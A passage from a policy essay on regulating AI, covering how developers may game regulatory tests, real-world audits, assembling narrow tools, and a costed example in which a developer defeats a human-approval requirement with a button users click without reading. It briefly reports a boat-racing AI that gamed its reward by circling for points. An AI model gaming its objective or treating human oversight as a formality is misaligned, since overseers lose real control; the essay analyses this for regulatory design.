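Developers may optimise for whatever the regulator tests. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an AI that researchers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points instead of for winning. It drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes a company doing much the same. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

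Testing in real use is the usual remedy. US carmakers have to test customers' cars at several mileages, and the government can order a recall. An AI regulator could similarly examine a sample of real conversations and actions, while protecting users' privacy. This works only if someone actually does the checks. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies.

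Narrow tools can also combine into a general system. A developer could sell one program that plans, another that writes code and a third that operates a web browser, each covered by a safe harbour for narrow tools, and a customer could connect them in an afternoon. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. The regulator could assess the assembled system instead of its parts, but the firm that assembles it may know little about the models inside. If the parts are free to download, individuals may assemble the system themselves, with no firm involved.

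A strict country might also lose AI development to others, though the historical evidence is mixed. Hart reports that multinational companies often design for the strictest large market because they expect other markets to catch up, and Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation moved toward the stricter American model. A rule on sales would also cover imports, but it would protect less against models running abroad, which can attack computers in countries where nobody has sold them.

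A rule on sales also wouldn't cover AI that a developer keeps for itself. A company could use an unapproved model to trade shares or design its next model, and slower reviews would increase the pressure to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach is better here because it can require regular reports on internal systems too.

The loss of useful generality is a harder objection to answer. Much of what people value in a general assistant, such as advice about a difficult colleague, can't be checked against a correct answer. A ban on everything unverifiable would eliminate these uses and would probably not last. A regulator could leave low-risk conversation alone and require verification only where an AI can move money, change medical treatment or control machinery. Even there, it could offer unverified systems a slower review instead of banning them.

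### A rule worked through

Suppose a country requires a four-month, $30 million review for any AI agent that can act without human approval and is built on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The review takes only two weeks if every action the agent takes has to pass through a gate, a small program that enforces published limits on spending, data access and changes to other computers. To qualify for the shorter review, the developer must also supply a machine-checked proof that the agent can't bypass the gate.

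A developer expects its new agent to earn $200 million a month for a year before a better model replaces it. The developer has four ways to respond.

| Response | Main costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the full review | Four months of lost sales, plus $30 million | $830 million |
| Build the gate | $60 million to build, two weeks of lost sales, and 10% of later revenue because the gate blocks some useful work | $390 million |
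| Train a weaker model below the threshold | 15% of a year's revenue | $360 million |
| Add an "approve" button | 5% of a year's revenue, because some customers dislike it | $120 million |

The developer adds the button, and customers soon learn to click it without reading. The agent is then legally under human control but works almost exactly as before.

The regulator could respond by counting approval only if a trial shows that users notice and reject most harmful actions planted among ordinary ones. Customers would then have to read carefully, and if that cost the developer 40% of its revenue, or $960 million, the approval button would become its worst option. The developer would instead train a slightly less capable model that falls below the threshold but is just as general and no easier to verify.

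If the regulator replaced the compute threshold with Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger, a weaker model from the same developer would need review too, so building the gate would become the cheapest response. The underlying model would remain general, but outsiders could verify that its actions stay within certain limits. A gate can enforce a spending limit, for example, but can't detect whether an email is manipulative.

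The result depends heavily on how much useful work the gate blocks. With these numbers, the developer prefers the gate if it costs less than about 29% of later revenue. Above that, the full review is cheaper. A competitor that spends $900 million a year on research would need neither the gate nor the review, and could sell an unrestricted agent until the government lowered the trigger.
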